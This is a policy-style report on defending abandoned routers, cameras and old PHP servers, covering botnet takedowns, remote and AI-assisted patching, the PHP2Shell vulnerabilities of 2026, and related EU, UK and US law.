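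The most useful product of a takedown for protecting the devices may be the sinkhole's list of infected addresses. After the Sality operation, the Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers to notify victims, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Providers would have to act on such a list quickly. The imaginary provider with 20,000 infected households and room for 100 in quarantine could quarantine only about 1,400 of them in six weeks. A port block or a filter for the known exploit could cover all 20,000 in that time, provided the attack comes from outside the home. Police could confidentially warn providers before a takedown, so that these blocks are in place when the botnet loses control of its devices and rival botnets start looking for them.

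## Repairing, disabling or replacing software on other people's devices

Filters and takedowns do not fix a vulnerable device, and quarantine leads to a fix only if the owner acts. The alternative is to repair or replace the device's software, or to disable the device. Internet providers, owners, outside programmers and vigilantes have all tried this.

| Route | Access needed | Devices within reach | Undoing a bad change | Who answers for damage |
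|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update pushed by the provider | The provider's management system and firmware the router accepts | Routers the provider manages | Push the old version; replace a router that no longer starts | The provider |
| Replacement firmware, such as OpenWrt | The owner's password or physical access | Models that volunteers support, if the owner acts | Reinstall the maker's firmware, sometimes by opening the case | The owner |
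| Third-party patch | Administrator access, with no signature check in the way | Few so far | Restore a saved copy | Whoever installs it |
| Vigilante change | A break-in | Any device the exploit works on | A restart at best, a new device at worst | In practice, nobody |

### Why outsiders can't simply fix the software

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and compile it into machine instructions. A device contains only the instructions. Much of its firmware may come from open-source projects, but *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) points out that outsiders still lack the maker's private code, its own changes and the settings it used to compile the code. The encryption library OpenSSL alone has more than 20 such settings.

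Many devices also reject firmware that their maker hasn't signed. The maker signs each file with a secret key, and the device checks the signature before installing the file. The bootloader, the small program that starts first and loads everything else, can also be locked so that it checks the signature at every start. Unsigned firmware then won't run even if somebody writes it directly to the storage chip.

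Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* shows how much outsiders can still learn about discontinued products. The security company broke into two such devices for a competition in February 2025. One was a Netgear WGR614v9 router. Netgear still offered its firmware for download, and a connector on the circuit board gave access to the running system. The other was the Bitdefender Box, a home security appliance whose update servers had gone offline. The team copied firmware from its storage chip and found what was probably the last firmware version inside copies of the companion phone app.

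The Box accepted only signed firmware, but it did not check whether a signed file was older than the installed version. The team could therefore reinstall an old version and exploit a flaw that Bitdefender had since fixed. An attacker on the home network could do the same, although the signature check prevented owners from installing their own repairs.

### Updates from the provider

Many providers manage their customers' routers through a standard called TR-069. OpenWrt's *TR-069 / CWMP* lists firmware management, configuration and diagnostics among the standard's functions. About one billion broadband devices use TR-069, according to RCR Wireless News' *Modernize and maintain broadband CPEs and services*.

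That figure does not show how many of the devices still get fixes. A provider can push a fix, as Deutsche Telekom did against Mirai, only if one exists, and end-of-life routers rarely get new ones. Without a fix, a provider can still change a router's settings, for example by turning off remote administration, which may be enough to stop attacks from the internet. But TR-069 rarely helps with cameras or routers that customers bought themselves.

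Lumen (2024) reports that an attack in October 2023 permanently disabled hundreds of thousands of routers at one American provider within 72 hours, and that they had to be replaced. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* identifies the provider as Windstream and attributes the failures to a malicious firmware update, which resetting the routers did not fix.

Scans showed that 49% of the provider's modems disappeared, but the share destroyed was probably smaller. Lumen later concluded that the attack had mainly hit routers made by ActionTec, and that the provider's own response might explain why other models disappeared. About 230,000 of 1.24 million devices, a little under a fifth, had been ActionTec routers.

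A provider can reduce the risk of causing such damage by updating a few routers first. Some routers keep the previous firmware in a second storage area and return to it if the new version fails to start. If a router still fails, the provider knows who the customer is and can send a replacement.

### Replacement firmware

OpenWrt is free router firmware that volunteers maintain. Installing it gives an abandoned router a maintainer again, which no network defence can do. But the router may accept only firmware signed by its maker. Humphries explains in *You Bought It, They Bricked It* that even an unlocked router may depend on proprietary drivers, the maker's private code for operating its chips.

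The owner also has to know that OpenWrt exists, install it and keep it up to date. Updates matter because C0XMO spread through outdated copies of DD-WRT, a similar system. In a 2026 discussion on OpenWrt's forum, *How secure is openwrt for Anthropic’s "Mythos" AI?*, one user worried that AI could scan open code for flaws, while another replied that volunteers could also fix it faster. The choice is easier for an end-of-life router, because AI can find flaws in the maker's compiled firmware too, and nobody will fix those. Replacement firmware is a good option for a capable owner, but most neglected routers will not get it.

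Humphries took a less drastic approach and replaced only the application that manages a device. Apple has retired its AirPort routers and will not support their management application on its latest operating systems. Humphries used OpenAI's Codex to work out the routers' undocumented protocol and build a compatible application, then tested it on six AirPort models. Humphries estimates that repeating the work this way would take a person four to five days, compared with months by hand.

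The new application keeps the routers usable but does not fix flaws in their firmware, so it could keep vulnerable routers online for longer. The experiment shows why changing a device remotely is risky. Codex judged three separate changes equivalent to the single batch that Apple's application sent, but the router rejected them. After some tests, Humphries had to reset routers by hand.

### Patching compiled code

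If a flaw is in an open-source component, somebody may already have published a fix. Jänich and colleagues built a tool that transfers such a fix to a device's compiled software:

1. They compile a corrected version of the component from its public source code.
2. The tool finds the vulnerable function in the device's copy by comparing the two versions.
3. It matches the blocks of instructions that are the same in both. The blocks left over roughly correspond to the flaw and its fix.
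4. It copies the fix into the device's version and adjusts the addresses that the instructions refer to.

The tool patched 126 of 131 cases (96%) in 30 firmware images. These cases involved only six flaws, and 90 of the cases came from three flaws in one compression library. The researchers confirmed that the patched components still worked, but could not test whether the flaws were gone. In a separate test that included working exploits, the tool succeeded in 32 of 42 cases (76%). This second rate is a better guide to how often the tool makes a device safer. The researchers ran all the tests on a desktop computer.

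This approach cannot repair a flaw in the maker's private code, such as command injection in an administration page, because there is no public fix to copy. *AutoPatch* (Salehi, 2024) reports that an earlier tool fixed more than 90% of 62 flaws on four embedded devices, but that tool had a similar limit because each fix started from an official patch.

AI makes parts of this work much easier. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a compiled function back into approximate source code, lets someone edit it, and fits the recompiled function into the original program. Three AI models from 2025 tried to patch the same three flaws, and succeeded in all 27 trials with the tool and in none of 27 without it. Eighteen people succeeded in all 54 attempts with the tool and in two of 54 without it.

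The models were given the published source-code fix, so they were translating a known repair. Without the tool, they often wrote the right fix at first but abandoned it when errors in the reconstructed code made the tests fail. The flaws were in standard command-line programs, not device firmware.

Newer models can edit machine code directly. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that asked six models to change the behaviour of small compiled programs in specific ways. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 of 100 tasks when given only the request and the program's raw bits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 33, but in 96 when it also received a disassembler listing, which shows the instructions in readable form. None of the other four solved more than 39, even with the listing.

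The programs were only about 1.5 kilobytes long, and each change corresponded to one line of source code. Chacón Sartori cites earlier research in which the median security fix changed seven lines. The models were also told what behaviour to change, whereas someone repairing a router first has to understand the flaw.

Kelson's *AI-assisted binary patching to fix an abandoned router's DHCP bug* describes the case closest to real maintenance. A network of more than 45 end-of-life routers was sending a central server about 200 duplicate requests a second. Kelson reported the bug on the vendor's community forum and got no response. An AI model then suggested where to change the code and checked the new instructions, while Kelson tested everything on a real router. Replacing eight bytes stopped the duplicates.

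Before changing anything, Kelson's script checked that it had found exactly the expected file and saved the original. But the bug was not a security flaw, and the public source code already showed how to fix it. The patch was also safe only because these routers used a particular network configuration, which Kelson knew but someone patching strangers' routers might not.

Testing is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than writing the patch. *FirmCure* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to get router and camera firmware running on an ordinary computer. Two of the firmware images failed to become fully usable within a 45-minute limit, and heavily customised firmware may not run at all. Even a successful run can't show that a real router's Wi-Fi will still work after the patch.

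A patch also gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's Mythos model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). If only a tenth of a router model's owners installed a third-party patch, attackers could study the patch to break into the remaining routers. This risk matters much less if attackers are already using the flaw.

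### Releasing the code and the authority to use it

One way vendors could make these repairs easier is source-code escrow, in which an independent organisation holds a copy of the code and releases it when support ends or the vendor closes. The copy would need to include the build tools and settings, or volunteers would have to reconstruct them.

Having the source code would not be enough to install a repair on a device that checks software signatures. Humphries proposes that vendors provide a way to operate the device locally, release the information and authority that replacement software needs, or transfer trust to a controller that the owner authorises. Laws could require this, but the technical design also matters, because publishing the secret signing key would let volunteers sign repairs but also let attackers sign malware that every remaining device would accept.

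A safer final update would let someone standing at the device approve other firmware, perhaps by holding a button. The same update could turn off remote administration by default, which would protect owners who never install anything else. The vendor has to send this update before shutting down the update system, so it would not help products whose vendors have already gone.

Released code also needs someone willing to maintain it. Volunteers are more likely to maintain code for popular device models. Their work could still cover many devices, because a few models account for a large share of those online.

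### Hajime and BrickerBot

Two pieces of malware from 2016 changed other people's devices without permission. Hajime closed some of the ports that other malware used, while BrickerBot destroyed devices its author thought nobody could secure.

In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked Hajime for four months in 2018. The malware blocked four ports as soon as it infected a device, including the usual Telnet port, and then looked for more devices to infect. It had not launched any attacks by the time of the study. But its operator could send new code to every device, so owners had to trust a stranger not to change the botnet's purpose.

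The protection was also incomplete. Hajime did not block port 80, which it later used to enter some routers itself. At first, restarting a device removed both Hajime and its port blocks. A version that survived restarts arrived in March 2018, but only for one type of processor. Hajime also blocked port 7547, and doing so could have stopped providers from managing routers remotely.

Hajime's size is fairly well established. Herwig and colleagues found about 40,000 active bots at a time, with a peak of 95,746 shortly after the operator added a new exploit. They also collected 10.5 million identification keys, but this figure overcounts devices because a bot created a new key after an update or reinfection. The median key lasted about five hours, which suggests that many devices repeatedly lost Hajime and were reinfected.

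BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, described destroying devices as a last resort. The malware had 84 routines for securing devices, according to Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*. If the author considered a device impossible to secure, BrickerBot erased its storage.

BrickerBot's author claimed to have disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April, according to Silicon UK. By December the claim had reached ten million, according to BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*. The independent evidence is much more limited. IBTimes UK's *BrickerBot* reports that the security company Radware recorded 1,895 attempts on its honeypots in March 2017. This proves that the malware was active but is little indication of how many devices it destroyed.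 Radware's *BrickerBot.3* later judged the operation probably much larger than the company had first thought, but relied on the author's own account.

The claimed ten million devices would be about 17 times as many as Mirai had at its peak. That is possible, since BrickerBot also used exploits, but its author may have counted some devices more than once. The security company F5 compared the claim with a forecast of 8.4 billion connected devices in use and called it barely a blip. But most of those devices were never exposed to the internet, so the comparison understates the claimed effect.

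The harm to owners is easier to confirm. Loeb's (2017) article about BrickerBot describes an attack on modems at the Indian provider BSNL that left thousands of users without internet access for an extended period. A local newspaper reported that modems were still vulnerable after a reset, even with new passwords. These customers lost their connections without getting a lasting repair. A Radware researcher also warned that BrickerBot could not avoid medical devices or emergency services' equipment.

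Neither case shows whether such changes reduce attacks. The number of Mirai bots fell to about 100,000 in early 2017, while both Hajime and BrickerBot were active, but nobody can separate their effects from those of patches and rival malware. Any benefit was temporary, as Aisuru's later growth shows. BrickerBot's author also published its source code when he retired, which let other criminals reuse it, according to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*. SC Magazine reports that he told Bleeping Computer the project had begun to distort public perception of the threat.

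### Whether to authorise remote repair

Some of this harm came from the vigilantes' methods rather than from remote repair itself. An authorised repairer could test a change, tell owners about it and replace devices that stopped working. American courts have already let the FBI delete malware from routers, though the deletions left the routers' flaws in place.

The main argument for changing software on other people's devices is that many owners will never act, while attackers change the same devices without caring what breaks. A repair can also reach people much faster than quarantine, because a provider could send a new setting to every router it manages within days.

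The main argument against is that nobody knows everything a stranger's device is used for, and a failed repair can cut off the connection needed to correct it. Rare failures are hard to catch in advance. If a repair ruins a share *b* of devices, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a trial on *n* devices is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*.

Suppose a repair ruins one router in a thousand. A trial on 45 routers, the number in Kelson's network, would have only about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. A trial would need about 3,000 routers to have a 95% chance. Repairing a million routers without such a trial would leave about 1,000 households offline, and the repair might mostly benefit other people.

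The case for authorised repair is therefore strongest for routers that a provider already manages. The provider can start by changing settings, which doesn't require source code and is easy to reverse, and it can warn customers and let them opt out. A third-party patch is worth the extra risk if attackers are already exploiting a flaw that no setting or filter can block and the provider has replacement routers ready. For a camera or storage box that nobody manages, it is usually safer to block the port and contact the owner. Disabling such a device is hard to justify unless the owner agrees or already has a replacement.

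## Old versions of PHP and protection by hosts and proxies

A web host runs the machines that serve its customers' websites, so it can change their software much more easily than anyone can change the software on a stranger's camera. Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, tested that advantage in October 2026. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. The PHP project fixed the flaws only in the versions it still supported, so someone else had to protect sites on older versions.

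### How the flaws work

PHP uses worker processes that each handle one web request after another. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, describes in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) what can go wrong between requests.

- **The memory-limit flaw** (CVE-2026-109618) involves the cap on how much memory a request may use. If a request reaches the cap at exactly the wrong moment, PHP leaves half-prepared data behind and later treats it as complete, which corrupts memory.
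- **The stale-state flaw** (CVE-2026-109619) appears after a fatal error. The worker can keep a reference to memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request may then use that memory after PHP has released it.

Either flaw let an attacker without a password run commands on the server. The danger was greatest on servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, a setup called mod_php. There, a request could trigger the memory-limit flaw before any of the website's own code ran, so writing that code securely didn't protect the site. In PHP-FPM, which runs PHP in processes separate from the web server, the confirmed attacks had to go through the site's code.

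### From first signs to a leak

In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, 17 of them relevant to security, and notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. While fixing one of these issues, a developer found the first signs of the memory-limit flaw.

Nobody could show a working attack at the time, and every possible fix had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing sites, and others would have needed changes to many extensions written by outside developers. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

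AI-assisted research showed that the flaw could be exploited. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack twelve days later, on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported further routes of attack on 24 August. An attacker could plausibly have found the flaw too.

The developers then spent about ten weeks on a fix. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a private effort to get patches to the largest web hosts before publication. The Hacker News reports that publication was planned for 22 October. The two CVE numbers began circulating online on the afternoon of 20 October, and details of the flaws also leaked. PHP announced an emergency release that day and published fixes for versions 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5 at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

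The project was short of people throughout. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors and appeals for sponsors. From 1 July to mid-October the team published 15 CVEs and also handled over 100 reports that were wrong, duplicate or not reproducible. A grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, pays for a second team to help with this work. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) announces that one of that team's members joined only for a short term. More money would probably have brought an earlier fix, but it would not by itself have settled the disagreement over which fix to choose.

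### How many sites had no official fix

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists PHP 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected, a range of more than a decade of releases. The PHP project released no fix for versions up to 8.1. The four figures for the size of the problem count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not the total |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.65 million hosts showing PHP 7.4 | Machines that give this version when they reply | Leaves out other old versions and machines that hide theirs; one machine can hold hundreds of sites |
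| About 31% of WordPress sites on unsupported versions | Websites that use one publishing program | Leaves out every other PHP site |
| Roughly half of all PHP sites on older versions | Websites of every kind | A researcher's estimate, given without a method |
| More than 22.6 million exposed instances | Systems that the flaws might affect | Not limited to unsupported versions |

The estimate of half comes from Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify, whom Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, interviewed. It can be squared with the WordPress figure only if other PHP sites are much more out of date. Suppose WordPress runs 60% of PHP sites. For half of all PHP sites to be on old versions, the share among the others would have to be

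(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.31) / 0.40 ≈ 0.79.

That figure is possible, since many custom-built sites have had no developer for years, but it is high. A reasonable estimate is that between a third and a half of PHP sites run a version the PHP project no longer supports.

The number with no fix was smaller, because other organisations maintain some old versions. Red Hat released a security update for PHP 7.4 in February 2026 (*RHSA-2026:2470*), more than three years after the PHP project stopped supporting that version. A server showing 7.4 may therefore be maintained or unmaintained, depending on where its operator got the software. The same problem affects newer versions. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) points out that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still shows PHP 8.3.6, although the official fix for that branch is 8.3.36.

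### Protection that didn't need the site's owner

Hosts, proxies and software distributors had five main ways to protect a site whose owner did nothing.

| Defence | What it covers | What it breaks or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual patching at a proxy | Any PHP version, if visitors reach the site through the proxy | New variants of the attack; sometimes legitimate requests |
| Rules on the host's servers | Sites on those servers, whatever route the request takes | The same |
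| Forced upgrade | The flaws fixed in the new version | Sites whose code depends on the old version |
| Backported fix | The old version, with its features unchanged | Servers that don't receive the distributor's updates |
| Taking the site offline | Every attack that arrives through the site | Everything the site is for |

A proxy such as Cloudflare stands between a website and its visitors. It decrypts each request and drops any that match a rule for a known attack. This filtering works the same way however old the server's PHP is.

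These rules can be ready quickly. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company turned the leaked details into a virtual patch and released it at 10:13 UTC on 21 October, almost four hours before PHP's own fix. The virtual patch had blocked requests from 17 addresses by the time the CVE records became public. CrowdSec sells such protection, but the times it gives are specific enough to be useful.

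How much a rule protects depends on what it matches. OffSeq caught one attack tool that wrote "p2shell" into its requests. A rule that matched only that word would stop the tool until somebody changed the word. A better rule matches something the exploit needs, such as misuse of the feature that tracks upload progress, which attackers used to reach the stale-state flaw. The memory-limit flaw is probably harder to filter, because many kinds of request can use a lot of memory and blocking them all would stop ordinary uploads. An attacker who knows a server's real address can also go around the proxy, unless the server refuses direct connections. The Hacker News reports that the PHP team advises that only updating fully protects a server.

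Hosts can put similar rules on the servers themselves. Before the official fix came out, Reclaim Hosting, which serves mostly universities, added them to the files that control how Apache handles requests to each site. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that the company then upgraded managed sites on PHP 8.1 or older to 8.2, and had patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day. The company found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaws on its servers.

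An upgrade is a more lasting repair than a filter, but each new version of PHP removes or changes some features. A site written for 7.4 can fail on 8.2, possibly in a part that nobody checks for weeks. Hosts also have to upgrade again when a version loses support. When PHP's *News Archive* (2026) announced version 8.6 on 19 November, the 8.2 branch was due to lose security support within six weeks. A host that moved its customers to 8.2, the oldest supported version, will soon have to move them again.

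Backporting, or adding the fix to the old version, avoids most of this disruption. CloudLinux's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026) reports that the company had fixed packages for every version from 5.2 to 8.5 less than seven hours after PHP released its fix. The PHP project no longer supported twelve of those versions, and the oldest, 5.2, had its last official release in 2011. The speed suggests that old versions go without fixes mainly because nobody has taken responsibility for them, not because they are impossible to fix.

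Only servers that receive these packages benefit, and CloudLinux charges for its service. AlmaLinux, a free distribution, also backported the fixes, but only to the PHP versions it ships, according to its *php2shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). Backports can also arrive late. Three of the 13 flaws covered by Red Hat's February update for PHP 7.4 had CVE numbers from 2024. Even after an update, a running worker keeps using the old code until somebody restarts it. CloudLinux also warned that servers set to install only security updates would not get the new packages at first, because the packages were not yet labeled as security fixes.

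A host can combine these methods. The hosting company Upsun automatically redeployed its customers' applications, starting with those on PHP 8.2 and later. According to Upsun's *Critical PHP security patches*, filters at the edge of its network protected applications on PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 until patches for those versions were ready. *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told WordPress.com customers on the day of the release that they didn't need to do anything.

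Greig reports that several governments switched their sites off before the fixes came out, and that Nintendo also took services offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that banks and airlines in Japan did the same. Switching a site off makes sense for a day or two when a fix is on its way. If no fix is coming, it amounts to retiring the site. The owner of a forgotten site won't be there to make that choice, so the host would have to suspend it.

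### What the attackers managed

*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, from an address belonging to a commercial anonymity service. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. More probes arrived in the hours before the patches came out, and they differed enough for Amazon to suspect more than one attacker.

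Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Almost none seem to have succeeded. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack by 22 October. The company behind Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress, had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and knew of no confirmed compromise among the more than five million sites it protects.

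The Wordfence result is weaker evidence about old PHP than it looks. If the company could detect every break-in, zero cases among five million sites would mean a rate below about one in 1.7 million, but only for sites with a firewall and an owner who cared enough to install it. A site that nobody has updated since 2019 probably has neither, and a break-in there might go unnoticed for a long time.

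According to CrowdSec's figures, its customers' servers blocked 10,073 attack requests from 1,187 addresses between 21 and 25 October. Known forms of the attack need several requests to the same server, but half of the addresses sent only one request in the five days, and only 24 sent ten or more to a single server. About a third of the addresses appeared within five hours on 22 October. Most of these had earlier been used in attacks on React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in other web software, which suggests that one operator had switched existing machines to a new target. The number of new addresses fell from 612 on 22 October to about 130 a day over the weekend. For React2Shell, by contrast, the number of sources had grown 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

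Successful exploitation came later and on a small scale. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a honeypot on which the researcher Adel Karimi recorded 35 successful attacks against unpatched PHP 8.4.26. Karimi had deliberately made it an easy target by running only one worker, so the result shows that attackers had working code but not that it would work on an ordinary server. The security company Unit 42 linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

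The confirmed victims were firewalls, not websites. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) identifies the firewalls as Palo Alto Networks products and reports that no WordPress site had been compromised by 30 October. The defences described above did not apply to these firewalls, because a firewall with PHP built in usually stands at the edge of a network with no proxy in front of it, and no web host updates it.

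### Why mass compromise did not follow

Whittaker attributes the quiet first days to both the private notice to large hosts and the difficulty of the exploits. The evidence favours difficulty as the main reason. Early patches and quick action by hosts protected some sites, but they can't explain why attackers failed to break into large numbers of the others. Millions of servers could not all have been updated within a week, and many old ones had no official update to install.

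Tests of the public exploits support this. CrowdSec quotes the security company Sansec, which found that the code circulating online did not work against a default PHP installation. VulnCheck counted hundreds of supposed exploits on GitHub, but few were genuine. One genuine exploit defeated a common memory defence, but it needed PHP 8.4.26 and a particular configuration. Attackers usually have to adjust a memory-corruption exploit to the exact version and build they are targeting, which is laborious because PHP installations vary so much. Germany's cybersecurity agency, which had helped plan the release, had expected attackers to move much faster.

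The embargo probably still mattered, because skilled teams could build a working exploit even though the criminals couldn't. A researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had one in less than a day. Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that, according to its chief executive, works on standard production servers under load, in both mod_php and PHP-FPM, and gives full control of the machine. If the details had become public in August, attackers would have had ten weeks to develop a working exploit before any fix existed, and filter rules would have been the only protection for both supported and unsupported versions.

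The difficulty of the exploits therefore gave hosts time but did not make old versions safe. An old version is in one respect an easier target because its final release never changes, so an attacker with a working exploit can keep using it for years. AI models that write exploits will also make it easier to adapt one exploit to many versions.

More flaws have emerged since the October release. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one in the same upload-progress feature became public two days later. The PHP Foundation judged that it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026). The fixes of 19 November then covered seven critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*),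 including a gap in the October repair. AlmaLinux's *PHP 2026-11-19 security release* (2026) notes that the critical flaws need unusual setups. AlmaLinux had patched packages ready the same day.

The official November fixes again start at 8.2, so a server still running the project's own build of 8.1 or older now has at least nine critical flaws instead of two, if the new ones all affect its version. Anyone who backports fixes also has to repeat the work each time. A count of old versions before and after October would show whether the alarm led owners and hosts to upgrade, but that count is still missing.

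### Why hosts have an easier job than internet providers

A host has access and authority that an internet provider lacks. It can log in to the server, install a package and restart PHP, usually under a contract that already allows this. If a site stops working, the host can restore the old version remotely, which is much harder to do after a failed change to a home router.

One change also protects many more people. Reclaim Hosting finished its shared and managed servers in a day, whereas the European internet provider could quarantine only 100 customers at a time and had to wait for each to find the right device. Anyone who wanted to warn the defenders in advance could start with a few dozen hosts, proxies and Linux distributors, while no comparable group controls the world's old cameras.

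Proxies and hosts can also read the requests, which encryption hides from an internet provider. The drawback is that a proxy can read everything visitors send to the site, but many site owners already accept this in return for speed and protection against floods of traffic.

PHP's openness matters as much as any of this, because anyone may take the published fix, adapt it to version 5.6 and install the result. Doing the same for an abandoned router requires source code that outsiders don't have and often a signature they can't produce. A host is also more likely to act than the owner of a hijacked camera, because a compromised server can harm the host's other customers and its business.

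These advantages apply most fully to a flaw in PHP itself, because a host can replace PHP without changing a customer's website. In early 2026, however, VulnCheck counted far more newly exploited flaws in content management systems, including their plugins, than in routers. An abandoned plugin is part of the website, and removing it may break a shop's checkout page, so filtering is often the safest option.

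The advantages shrink further on servers that customers rent and manage themselves. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that even operators who were paying attention spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. The hosting company normally cannot log in to such a server. It can filter traffic, warn the customer or disconnect the machine, much as an internet provider can.

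## Legal powers and duties

A web host's contract usually gives it the right to replace a customer's old copy of PHP. Someone who wants to filter, disconnect or repair a stranger's router needs another source of authority. The relevant laws apply to devices not yet sold, devices already in use, or the networks that connect them. Most recent legislation applies to new devices. It should reduce the number of products that lose support early, but it does little for the millions of routers and cameras already online. Their protection depends on a much smaller body of law about installed devices and networks.

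### Devices not yet sold

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 demands the most of manufacturers. It covers most connected hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must fix flaws in a new product throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use it. The minimum is five years, unless people will probably use the product for less. The Act's preamble names routers among the products that often last longer and should get longer support. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends, and the device should show its owner a notice when that date arrives, if it can.

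The Act's reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover older products. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users.

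No provision of the Act ends these duties when support ends. A manufacturer doesn't have to fix an end-of-life camera, but it must report known attacks on the camera. Such a duty could have helped the owners of the old Zyxel routers, who waited a week after GreyNoise's public warning for Zyxel's own advisory. A vendor that has closed can't report anything, but the Act requires a manufacturer that is about to close to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

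Even with the new support periods, some devices will stay in use after support ends. Suppose routers bought in December 2027 come with the minimum five years of support. If owners retire 10% of the remaining units each year, 59% will still be in use when support ends. The Act delays the problem and makes the end date visible, but does not make anyone responsible for removing those routers.

Britain's product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, require less. They ban default passwords that every unit shares, and they make manufacturers publish a contact for reporting flaws and the date until which they will supply security updates. The rules set no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by promising a very short one. The password rule would have kept many devices out of the first Mirai botnet, but it doesn't apply to devices sold before the rules took effect.

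The United States has no general federal equivalent. In 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, checked 184 connected products and could not find out how long nearly 89% of them would receive updates. In 2025, Consumer Reports and allied groups proposed a model state law that would require manufacturers to disclose a guaranteed support period and notify owners as its end approaches. It would also require internet providers to replace routers they had supplied once support ended, which is one of the few proposals that would reach devices already in homes.

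Proposals for releasing code or keys have made less progress. The EU Act's preamble contains a non-binding request that manufacturers consider releasing source code when support ends. American copyright law bans breaking digital locks on software, but exempts owners who want to install other software on their routers. The government renewed this exemption for three years in 2024. It doesn't cover distributing a tool that breaks the lock, so it mainly helps people who can write their own. A law implementing Humphries' proposal would have to require vendors to provide the means of installing replacement software, because permission to break the lock is of little use to most owners.

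Liability law may also push manufacturers to provide updates. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for injury, property damage or data loss caused by a product that became unsafe because its maker failed to supply a security update. A company whose website is taken down by traffic from other people's hijacked cameras would have no claim under the directive, although this is the typical harm from hijacked devices.

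### American limits on foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment before it can go on sale in the United States, added all foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. New models could no longer get approval (FCC, 2026), but shops could keep selling models that were already approved, and owners could keep using the routers they had.

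The restriction depends on where a company makes a router, which is a poor indicator of whether anyone maintains it. A foreign-made model with ten years of promised updates needs a special exemption, while an approved model can stay on sale after its support ends. The FCC cited Volt Typhoon among its reasons, but the routers in that group's botnet were mostly end-of-life models from Cisco and NetGear, both American companies. The restriction would cover such routers if the companies made them abroad, but it would not require anyone to support or retire them.

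The restriction also nearly created unmaintained software. In October 2025, the FCC had barred manufacturers from modifying equipment on the Covered List, and it treats new firmware as a modification. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) acknowledged that this would have stopped even security updates for routers already in homes. On the day it listed the routers, the FCC therefore suspended the ban on updates until 1 March 2027.

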